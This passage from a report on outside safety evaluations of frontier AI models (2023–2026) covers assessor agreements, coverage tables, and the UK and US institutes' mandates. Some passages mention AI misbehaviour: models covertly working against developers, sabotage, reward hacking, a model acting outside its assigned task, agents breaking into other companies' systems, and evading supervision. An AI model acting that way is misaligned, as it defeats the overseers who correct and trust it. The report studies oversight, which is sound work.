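Anthropic may intend the first tier as a trial period. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. METR also started with a smaller assignment earlier in 2026, when it reviewed a single section of Anthropic's February risk report. Starting small is reasonable when a company is about to share sensitive information, but it also means that biological risks won't get fuller outside scrutiny until Anthropic decides to allow it.

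Anthropic may add more evaluators. It is working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. It is also in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI published a list of areas that it wanted outsiders to assess. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI expected to divide some of the work among several assessors according to their expertise. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* gives the full list:

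- safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately;
- critical safeguards, for models in use inside the company and outside it;
- capabilities in chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement risk;
- serious incidents in which a model has behaved in a misaligned way.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator has its own remit.

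| Evaluator | Main question | Material | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI detect it? | Agreed models, training data and test results | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Internal models and training runs | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
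| METR | What misaligned behaviour did one large training run produce? | Saved versions and records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Selected tests and a handful of models | OpenAI decides whether to grant further access |

Almost all this work concerns loss of control. Transluce comes closest to covering another risk domain, because the tests it will review include some for manipulation by the model. None of the four assessors is assigned to measure chemical, biological or cyber capabilities, although OpenAI had listed them as a priority in September. OpenAI explains that the first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. It also commissions other outside tests that cover some of these capabilities, such as SecureBio's work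 on Astra. But hiring four assessors instead of one has mainly deepened the examination of loss of control and added very little coverage of other risks.

Apollo's four-month assignment inside OpenAI, with a team of six, is the longest whose length has been published. The team will assess four agreed claims, mostly about what models tend to do. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the agreement limits Apollo to those claims and to specified models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the final selection.

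These limits matter most for problems that nobody anticipated. If a conversation with an engineer led Apollo to suspect a problem with a model outside the agreement, Apollo would need OpenAI's consent to investigate. Apollo plans to list in its reports the questions it could not assess, which should show readers at least some of the limits of its scope.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are broad enough and good enough. It may also use some of its own tools on the models available to it. It can ask for more access as it goes and will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will see results for only part of what it examined. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee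 of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full findings.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to classify. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information. They will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Forum's terms, it is largely supplementation, since Goodfire adds a skill to OpenAI's own effort. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a coverage table should label it separately from an independent evaluation.

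### METR's priorities inside a selected training run

OpenAI describes METR as free to set its own assessment priorities. That freedom is real, but it applies only inside several choices that the agreement has already made. The passages of OpenAI's post quoted by Mowshowitz show how the choices nest:

1. The subject is misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.
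2. The object is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards that shape its later behaviour.
3. The material includes saved versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts in training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring.
4. Within those limits, and subject to agreed resources and safety arrangements, METR decides what to look for first, how to search the records and which experiments to run.

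OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a further assessment whose scope is OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

METR had wanted a broader assessment than the one agreed with OpenAI. In October it proposed alignment assessments that would look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Ideally, assessors would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own statement.

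The largest run is a defensible place to start because it is likely to affect the company's most capable models, and a well-defined body of records makes a thorough search more feasible. Serious misbehaviour in that run would be a problem for OpenAI whatever happened in other runs, but if METR finds little, readers would still need evidence that other training, with different tasks and rewards, had gone equally well.

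In ordinary commissioned tests, too, a developer may choose the domain, the model version and the number of days before the evaluator chooses its methods. An evaluator's statement that it set its own priorities is therefore incomplete without an account of who set those limits. Someone drawing up an assignment can make this clear by recording each choice separately and naming who made it.

### Scarce expertise or self-interest

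The AI industry attributes gaps in outside testing to a shortage of qualified evaluators. A less charitable explanation, which could also be true, is that companies keep outsiders away from questions whose answers could delay a release or embarrass the company.

If a shortage of qualified evaluators were the main cause of gaps in testing, different developers would tend to leave the same domains untested, because they all draw on the same evaluators. They would give those evaluators wide scope and fill a gap soon after a competent tester became available. If self-interest were the main cause, the gaps would vary with which findings could harm each company. Developers would turn down willing experts, and evaluators who published unwelcome findings would get less work.

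There is good evidence that specialised staff are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred worldwide. This is consistent with the Forum's assessment, and the researchers do not obviously share the Forum's interest in the matter. Some areas also lack methods. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later said that the field lacked good approaches to overseeing many agents working together, and that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident.

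The same investigation shows that a shortage of evaluators is not a complete explanation. According to Mother Jones, the team initially had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six. OpenAI controlled how long the investigators could stay, regardless of how few there were. METR later proposed a broader alignment assessment, which it was qualified and willing to do, but OpenAI agreed to a narrower one. A shortage of evaluators does not easily explain that decision, although concerns about security, cost or METR's own capacity might.

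Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticising the assessors' "very narrow scopes". OpenAI replies that embedded assessments are new, that no standards yet exist for them, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. This is a fair reason for a cautious first phase, but it will be less convincing if the scope has not widened by 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment.

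Some evidence also suggests that self-interest does not fully explain these choices. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the broadest access of any of its evaluators and waived any veto over its findings. Anthropic would probably not have chosen METR again if it had only wanted favourable reviews.

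Public pressure may help explain Anthropic's choice. The same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had recently become more open. A company can have selfish reasons to accept scrutiny when the public is watching, and to support research it needs anyway. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' systems, so outside work on alignment serves its interests as well as the public's.

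On the present evidence, scarcity probably explains a good part of why some rows of the coverage table are empty. It explains much less about the narrow remits given to evaluators who were qualified and available, where the developer's preferences and security concerns seem to matter more. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Refused requests.** If qualified evaluators ask to examine a domain and the developer says no, scarcity is not the reason. Transluce's promised list of declined requests will provide some of this evidence for one project.
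- **The date and terms of the search.** A developer that advertised early, with enough time and pay, has a better claim to have found nobody than one that began asking a week before release.
- **Differences between companies.** If one developer finds an outside tester for manipulation and a rival with similar resources does not, the rival's choices deserve more attention than the size of the field.
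- **Treatment after bad news.** Anthropic's continued work with METR is one encouraging case. A record across several evaluators and companies would be much stronger evidence.

Developers and evaluators hold most of this information, and a developer that believes the problem is a scarcity of evaluators can make a good case by publishing it. For each domain without an outside test, it could state whom it approached, when, what scope it offered and why the arrangement failed. The remedy is to train and fund more evaluators if no qualified one was available, or to change the terms on offer if one was available but the two sides could not agree on access.

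## Recording which domains were covered, 2023 to 2026

Developers and their evaluators publish a fair amount about the domains outsiders examined, but developers rarely explain why a domain went untested. The Future of Life Institute gathers much of this information for an index that grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The late 2025 edition covers eight developers, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine. Both editions draw on system cards and on a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. They are good sources for a first draft of a coverage table, but a system card or evaluator's report should take precedence wherever it differs from the index.

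### Rules for filling in the table

Two people can read the same system card and fill in different cells of the table, partly because developers use "external" loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a heading for external evaluations of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Under that heading, OpenAI writes that it ran the tests "in collaboration with" Gray Swan, a company that makes automated attack tools. This is less independent than a test that Gray Swan designed and ran alone, and a table that listed only the company's name would not show the difference.

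The labels below keep such differences visible.

| Entry | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Name alone | An outside organisation tested the model in this domain |
| Name, "no result" | The developer names the organisation and the domain, but neither has published a finding |
| "Unnamed" | The developer states the domain but does not identify the tester |
| Name, "built test" | An outsider designed or supplied a test that the developer ran |
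| Name, "review" | An outsider examined the developer's evidence without testing the model |
| "None" | The developer states that no outsider tested the domain |
| Blank | The published documents mention no outside test |

An organisation counts as external if the developer does not own or control it, even if the two have commercial ties, though those ties are worth noting. When the Institute asked about GPT-5.5's evaluators, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial or governance ties to it, but listed Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. This suggests that the last three have some financial relationship with OpenAI, which would not be surprising because OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors.

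The "built test" label prevents the most common mistake, which is to count organizations that helped build a test as external testers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute's index lists virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, biology tasks from the AI company Faculty, 23 private hacking challenges developed with Irregular, and simulated computer networks developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The index treats all of these as part of Anthropic's own evaluations and names only UK AISI and Apollo as external testers. A test built by outside specialists still has some value when the developer runs it, because specialists are likely to write better questions, but the developer chooses the settings and interprets the score.

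This record includes unnamed testers, because omitting them would understate the testing that took place. Their entries are weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company can check the testers' expertise or their ties to the company.

When a system card names a domain but gives no findings, the cell for that domain should read "no result". OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini has examples. It gives METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs a section each, with findings, but covers the US and UK government institutes in a single sentence. That sentence names the domains they examined, and an early version of the safeguards for the UK institute, but gives no findings. OpenAI may not be responsible for the omission, since it told the Institute that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private.

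Each entry also has to be listed under the model that was tested. OpenAI included METR among GPT-5.5's outside testers in its answers to the Institute, but noted that METR's work was "not directly for GPT 5.5", so METR should not appear in that model's table. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro discusses a laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI help, but the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of its generation. A few results cannot be assigned to a specific model. In 2024, UK AISI published findings on four leading models without revealing which was which, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

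The column depends on what the test measured, regardless of the evaluator's usual focus. Apollo specialises in what models tend to do, but in one of its o3 tests it instructed the model to sabotage another AI system and assessed how well the model did. That test belongs in the first column because it evaluated a capability.

Anyone coding a card should read all of it and record the date they read it. OpenAI put the outside assessments of o3 in one section of its card, but spread those of GPT-5.5 across the domains and placed Apollo's work under a heading about sandbagging. Cards also change after publication. The change log in Astra's card had six entries within four weeks, and OpenAI added a section to the o3 card about a year after the model came out. The online o3 card is now dated March 2024, although OpenAI released the model in April 2025.

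### GPT-5 in full

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the index lists nine outside organizations, far more than for any other model in that edition. It gives the scope of each organization's evaluation but not the findings, so the table below does not use the "no result" label.

| Risk domain | What the model can do | What it tends to do | Whether safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI | | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI |
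| Cyberattack | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | | CAISI, UK AISI (domain unclear) |
| Autonomy | METR | | |
| Deception | | Apollo | |
| Manipulation | | | |
| Psychosocial harm | | Microsoft (question unclear) | |

Five of the nine bodies examined biology: SecureBio, Gray Swan, CAISI, UK AISI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tried to break through the model's protections. Pattern Labs, CAISI and UK AISI examined cyberattack. The other three bodies examined autonomy, deception and psychosocial harm, one each. Because the two government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, each covered two domains, there were eleven assignments in total, eight of them in biology or cyberattack.

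Some boundaries between these domains are debatable. METR's scope included "strategic sabotage", which could count as deception. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, which some coders would classify as cyberattack. Microsoft's team examined "frontier harms", which could include biology, cyberattack and other domains. On the most generous reading, six bodies covered biology, five covered cyberattack and three covered deception, so biology and cyberattack would still be well ahead.

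Five bodies counted under one domain may also have answered different questions. Gray Swan and FAR.AI examined whether people could get round GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, while SecureBio examined the model's knowledge and capabilities. Only METR examined GPT-5's autonomy, so if its tasks missed something, no other outside test on the list was likely to catch it. OpenAI had done slightly better with o3 four months earlier, when both METR and UK AISI examined autonomy.

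Psychosocial harm means damage to people's mental health or relationships, for example when a chatbot encourages self-harm or fosters emotional dependence. Microsoft's AI Red Team was the only outside body that examined it. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells access to its models. In a Microsoft blog post on 7 August 2025, Sarah Bird, the company's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the team had found GPT-5 to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". CyberScoop reported this alongside the view of a tester named Gojsalic, who called his own team's scan results "terrible" and on a par with some open-source models. The two teams may well have measured different things. Microsoft had a commercial interest in a successful launch, but it also had good reason to test carefully, because its own customers would be using the model. Of the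 five domains that outsiders examined, this was the only one where the sole evaluator was a business partner of that size.

OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing summarised GPT-5's external evaluations but did not list psychosocial harm among the key risk areas. The summary covered evaluations in which outsiders used their own methods, and OpenAI may not have counted Microsoft's work on psychosocial harm among them. Still, a reader who relied on the post would not learn that anyone had examined the subject.

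OpenAI told the Institute that external evaluators completed their tests after GPT-5 was already in broad use inside the company, so the tests came before only the public release. This timing matters more for autonomy and deception than for biological misuse. A model that might sabotage research or evade supervision could do so inside the company, whereas the worry about biological misuse is mainly about outsiders with access to the model. xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that outside tests of their models finished before broad internal use. A coverage table can record this difference by listing both the test date and the date internal deployment began.

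### The other cards

The documents from 2023 and 2024 support only partial entries. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described more than 50 outside experts who probed the model in fields including biology, cybersecurity and international security. It also described a test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, run by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The experts' work counts as expert probing, and the Center's name goes in the capability cell for autonomy.

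METR tested the autonomous capabilities of GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* notes that outside evaluators at the time mostly worked with models with protections already in place, possibly because developers gave them little access to anything else. Capability entries from that period are therefore likely to be underestimates. Apollo's scheming results for o3 include o1 as a comparison, so Apollo had tested o1 as well, but the results do not show whether it did so before o1's release.

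The documents for 2025 and the first half of 2026 are fuller. The table below summarizes them, with one row per model and the three questions combined. "Group" means that the developer named several evaluators together without stating which one examined which domain.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Autonomy | Deception | Manipulation or social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | CAISI, UK AISI (no result) | Pattern Labs; CAISI, UK AISI (no result) | METR; UK AISI (no result) | Apollo | |
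| GPT-5 | SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | METR | Apollo | Microsoft |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SecureBio and others (built test) | Irregular, Carnegie Mellon (built test) | | UK AISI, Apollo | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed | | Unnamed |
| Grok 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Llama 4 | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Dyno Therapeutics (partner in one test) | UK AISI | | UK AISI | |
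| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, CAISI | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | | Apollo | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group | Group | Group | Group | Group |
| Muse Spark | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design (helped design and check tests) | Irregular | Apollo | Apollo | |
| Grok 4.1 | | | | | |

In 2025 Google took a different approach from OpenAI. External testers, whom Google did not name, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in four domains: autonomous systems, cybersecurity, CBRN and societal risk. Google told the Institute that it chose organisations for their expertise, that they included civil society groups and companies, and that they were free to pick their own methods. They had more than three weeks with the model, a long time by the field's standards, and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's own experts then rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports, so readers have only Google's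 account of what the testers found.

This was still much more than some competitors offered. The late 2025 index found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta had at least described some of its own tests for weapons and cyber risks, though it didn't give its methods for the weapons tests. For the two Chinese models, the index found no mention of internal tests in those domains either.

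xAI's Grok 4 falls somewhere in between. xAI answered that it had commissioned outside tests of a version without trained refusals, and that at least one evaluator had access for more than five weeks. It did not name the evaluators. The index gives no domains for the work, so every cell in the row has to read "unclear", however thorough the tests were.

By July 2026 the companies had partly changed places. Meta, which had previously mentioned no outside organisations, named eight for Muse Spark. The firms working on biology mostly helped Meta model threats, design experiments and interpret the results, so they were closer to contributors than to independent testers. Meta also had Scale AI test whether the model resisted harmful requests. Because Meta had bought a large stake in Scale AI the year before, that entry needs the same kind of note as Microsoft's work on GPT-5.

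Google began to name its evaluators, listing Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis for Gemini 3.1 Pro. External testers also examined harmful manipulation, including radicalisation, extremism and harms to democracy. Some of this detail comes from Google's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone recording the domains would need to check which version the manipulation testers had access to.

The index lists five organisations that OpenAI named for GPT-5.5, compared with nine for GPT-5, along with some individual testers for cyberattack. Nobody on the list examined psychosocial harm, and METR's work on autonomy concerned other models. GPT-5.5 was a smaller step than GPT-5, which might justify a shorter list, but OpenAI has not given that as the reason for the missing domains.

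UK AISI did most of the outside testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, covering cyberattacks and alignment. Nine biologists and two chemists also tried to get dangerous help from the model, but the index does not record whether they were from outside Anthropic.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so later models need entries from other documents. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio tested biology and Gray Swan took part in the prompt-injection tests. UK AISI also tested the model and found that it would sometimes pursue actions outside its assigned task, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026. This evaluation belongs under autonomy and counts as commissioned because METR marks it as a partnership with the developer.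 These entries are a minimum and don't show that the remaining domains were not covered for either model.

### Which cells developers fill

Eight of the eleven models in the condensed table have at least one external test in an identifiable domain. External evaluators tested seven of the eight for cyberattack, seven for deception, five for biology, five for autonomy, and three for manipulation or social harm.

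Biology ranks lower than expected, given that it had the most evaluators for GPT-5 and appears on every developer's list of risks. The "built test" rule explains why. Anthropic and Meta involved many outside biologists, but largely to prepare or interpret the companies' own evaluations. Counting those contributions as external tests would put biology at the top, with all eight models. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a coding decision that readers of a system card would not normally notice.

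The figures for deception also need care because most come from two organisations, Apollo and UK AISI, which account for every named entry in that column. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the same pattern on a larger scale. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal, which leaves roughly two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers fund some of them. If Apollo's methods have a weakness, it will affect the evidence on several companies' models.

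The published documents describe outside tests of safeguards for only four of the eleven models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Meta's Muse Spark). Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, provide some outside testing after release. Anthropic runs a private one that pays up to $35,000 for a new method of defeating its filters on dangerous biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first method that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five questions in a biological test set. Participants in both programmes sign confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little about what they tried. xAI's bounty excludes the model's behaviour. Bounties should have their own label in the table because nobody is responsible for covering the domain systematically.

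Some cells stayed empty for all eleven models. The index describes no outside test of whether a developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, which is the third question in the loss-of-control row. Apollo's embedded assessment at OpenAI, which covers detection, may change this. No outsider appears to have tested protections against manipulation specifically. The July index also found no mention of independent reviews of the companies' own dangerous-capability evaluations for any of the nine models it covered.

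Even where an external evaluation is recorded, the published account of it may be very short. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, and about two of those pages covered external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Anthropic's own alignment assessment took up 29 pages.

### The Belfer Center's count

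System cards cover only the outside work that developers choose to mention. Stephen Casper and three colleagues instead collected reports that outsiders had published, whether or not a developer had asked for them. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), identifies 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

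The 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cite about 166 evaluations that were not internal. An exact comparison is impossible because the two studies count different things and a single report can contain several evaluations. But outsiders clearly publish much more about frontier models than developers report in their cards. Some of the difference arises because most uncommissioned work appears after release, when the developer has already published its card. A coverage table based on cards alone will therefore miss many uncommissioned tests, and anyone who needs a fuller record for a model should search for those tests separately and label them as uncommissioned.

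The study's headline totals combine all kinds of risk, so they do not show whether uncommissioned testers concentrate on biology and cyberattack as much as commissioned evaluators do, or whether they fill the gaps that developers leave. Uncommissioned testers do not need a developer's agreement on scope, so they probably cover a wider range of risks, at least among harms they can study with a customer's level of access. Breaking down the 1,120 findings by domain would be the best available way to test this.

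The totals are more informative about what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Casper and colleagues classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a model change or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Still, an entry in a coverage table shows only that someone examined a domain, so a separate note should state what the developer did about any problem found.

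The researchers also introduced a bias when they narrowed 1,120 findings to 211, because they judged whether each finding was a credible hazard against the developers' own public safety frameworks. This is a fair way to hold companies to their stated standards, but it could exclude findings about harms that no framework lists, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The study's figures on company responses therefore provide little information about risks that developers have left out of their frameworks.

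### What a missing entry can show

Grok shows how a blank can mislead. The late 2025 index reported that xAI had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, and the July 2026 index reported that the system card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any. The information about Grok 4 came from xAI's answers to the Institute's questionnaire, and xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire. It may have had Grok 4.1 tested in the same way without disclosing it.

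Z.ai did answer, saying it had commissioned no external testing of GLM-5 before release. For the earlier GLM-4.6, it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under a government ministry. GLM-5 therefore gets "none" in every row, while Grok 4.1 gets blanks. Although Z.ai's entry looks worse, it is better evidence, and it would be wrong to penalise the company for answering more clearly.

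Differences in reporting can produce blanks too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Each contained useful details about biological and chemical testing that the other two lacked. Since reports omit details of the developers' own tests, it is not surprising that they omit details of outside tests too. OpenAI and Google have the final say over what their cards include about outside work. Brundage and colleagues add that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined over time. If so, a growing number of blanks could partly reflect shorter cards.

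A blank is still some evidence that no outside evaluator examined a domain, because companies like to advertise outside scrutiny. A developer that names evaluators for biology, cyberattack and deception would probably have named one for manipulation if it had hired one. The blanks in the GPT-5.5 row are therefore fairly good evidence that no outsider had a substantial assignment in those domains, although a government institute could have examined one privately. The blanks for Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 are much weaker evidence about any particular domain, because their developers named no outside evaluators at all.

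California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, should make blank entries more informative. If a large developer now releases a new frontier model and publishes nothing about third-party evaluators, either no outsider took part or the company has left out something it had to disclose. The law did not yet apply to xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which dates from November 2025. The law requires companies to disclose the extent of evaluators' involvement but not the domains they examined, so a company could comply by naming three evaluators, and the coder would still have to write "unclear" in every row.

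Asking the evaluators is often the quickest way to resolve a blank entry. METR stated in its report which subjects it had left out of its work on GPT-5, and it now marks which of its evaluations were partnerships. If every evaluator published a list like this, a coder could distinguish domains that nobody had examined from those where a developer had not disclosed the work.

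## Working with government institutes and their security priorities

When a developer gives a model to a government institute, the institute also helps decide which risks outsiders examine. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, work from priorities set by ministers and officials, and both concentrate on threats to national security. Together they took four of the eight outside assignments on biology and cyberattack for GPT-5, so their preferences partly explain the imbalance in that model's coverage.

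### How the voluntary agreements work

Neither institute can compel a company to submit an unreleased model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so five developers were now covered, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

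In the United States, the government largely sets the agenda. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, who expected the work to assess safeguards and reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks".

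The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), says it chose its domains after talking to industry and academia. It gave priority to significant, plausible risks that it or a partner had the skills to test. It selected models based on how many people would have access to them and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated partly from the computing power used in training.

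Developers still have a good deal of influence. A company decides whether and when to hand over a model, and which version. It may also shape the test itself, as OpenAI did by supplying the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5. A commissioned test covers a domain only if both sides agree to include it.

A government institute can test a system without approving it. The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to declare any system safe, and that it was not responsible for release decisions. It also keeps its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results. A developer that wants readers to know what an institute examined should therefore agree with the institute, before testing starts, on a description of the scope that can be published.

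### The founding brief and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The UK institute began in November 2023 with a much broader brief than it has now. Its founding paper was DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The paper listed four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, and large-scale disinformation.
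- **Societal impacts**, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security**, which in a coverage table would be the column on safeguards.
- **Loss of control**, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The institute did some early work on societal impacts. In one experiment, its researchers asked a language model to recommend careers for fictional teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13% when they were less affluent. The institute also appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead a team on societal impacts.

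None of this appeared in the British institute's best-known early test of a new model. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. Their November report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards.

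The British and American institutes each ran their own tasks on the upgraded Sonnet and compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's models. On cyber tasks that the British institute rated as apprentice level, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best comparison model. The American institute asked it to improve other machine-learning models, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. It averaged 57%, against 48% for the next-best model. Both institutes could usually get around the safeguards they tested.

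Because two institutes worked on the same domains, each could catch some of the other's mistakes. But neither tested societal impacts, even though one had a team for them, and this was before either government renamed its institute.

### The changes of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the government's AI institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

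Loss of control remained within the institute's scope. In his speech that day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed AI's potential to undermine human control among the institute's subjects, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack. Ten days later, in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister repeated the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

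Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. The joint test of Claude supports Hogarth's claim, but the founding paper does not, because it covered bias and discrimination separately. The new name probably affected the institute's testing of unreleased models less than it affected what the public could expect the institute to take on later.

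In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). CAISI would also compare American and foreign systems and represent American interests against what the department called burdensome foreign regulation.

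Under its mandate, CAISI is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but the mandate mentions these only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. American models could also behave covertly, and the mandate's examples of risks in domestic models do not include this. Because those examples follow the words "such as", CAISI is free to test for it, but a developer that wants such a test may have to propose it.

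Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described CAISI as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's view is more accurate for the risk domains, because the Claude test already focused on biology and cyberattack. Carvao's view better fits CAISI's purpose, which now includes promoting the industry whose models it evaluates.

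| Date | Source of the priorities | Domains named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK founding paper | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts; safety and security; loss of control |
| February 2025 | UK change of name | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; fraud; child sexual abuse; loss of human control |
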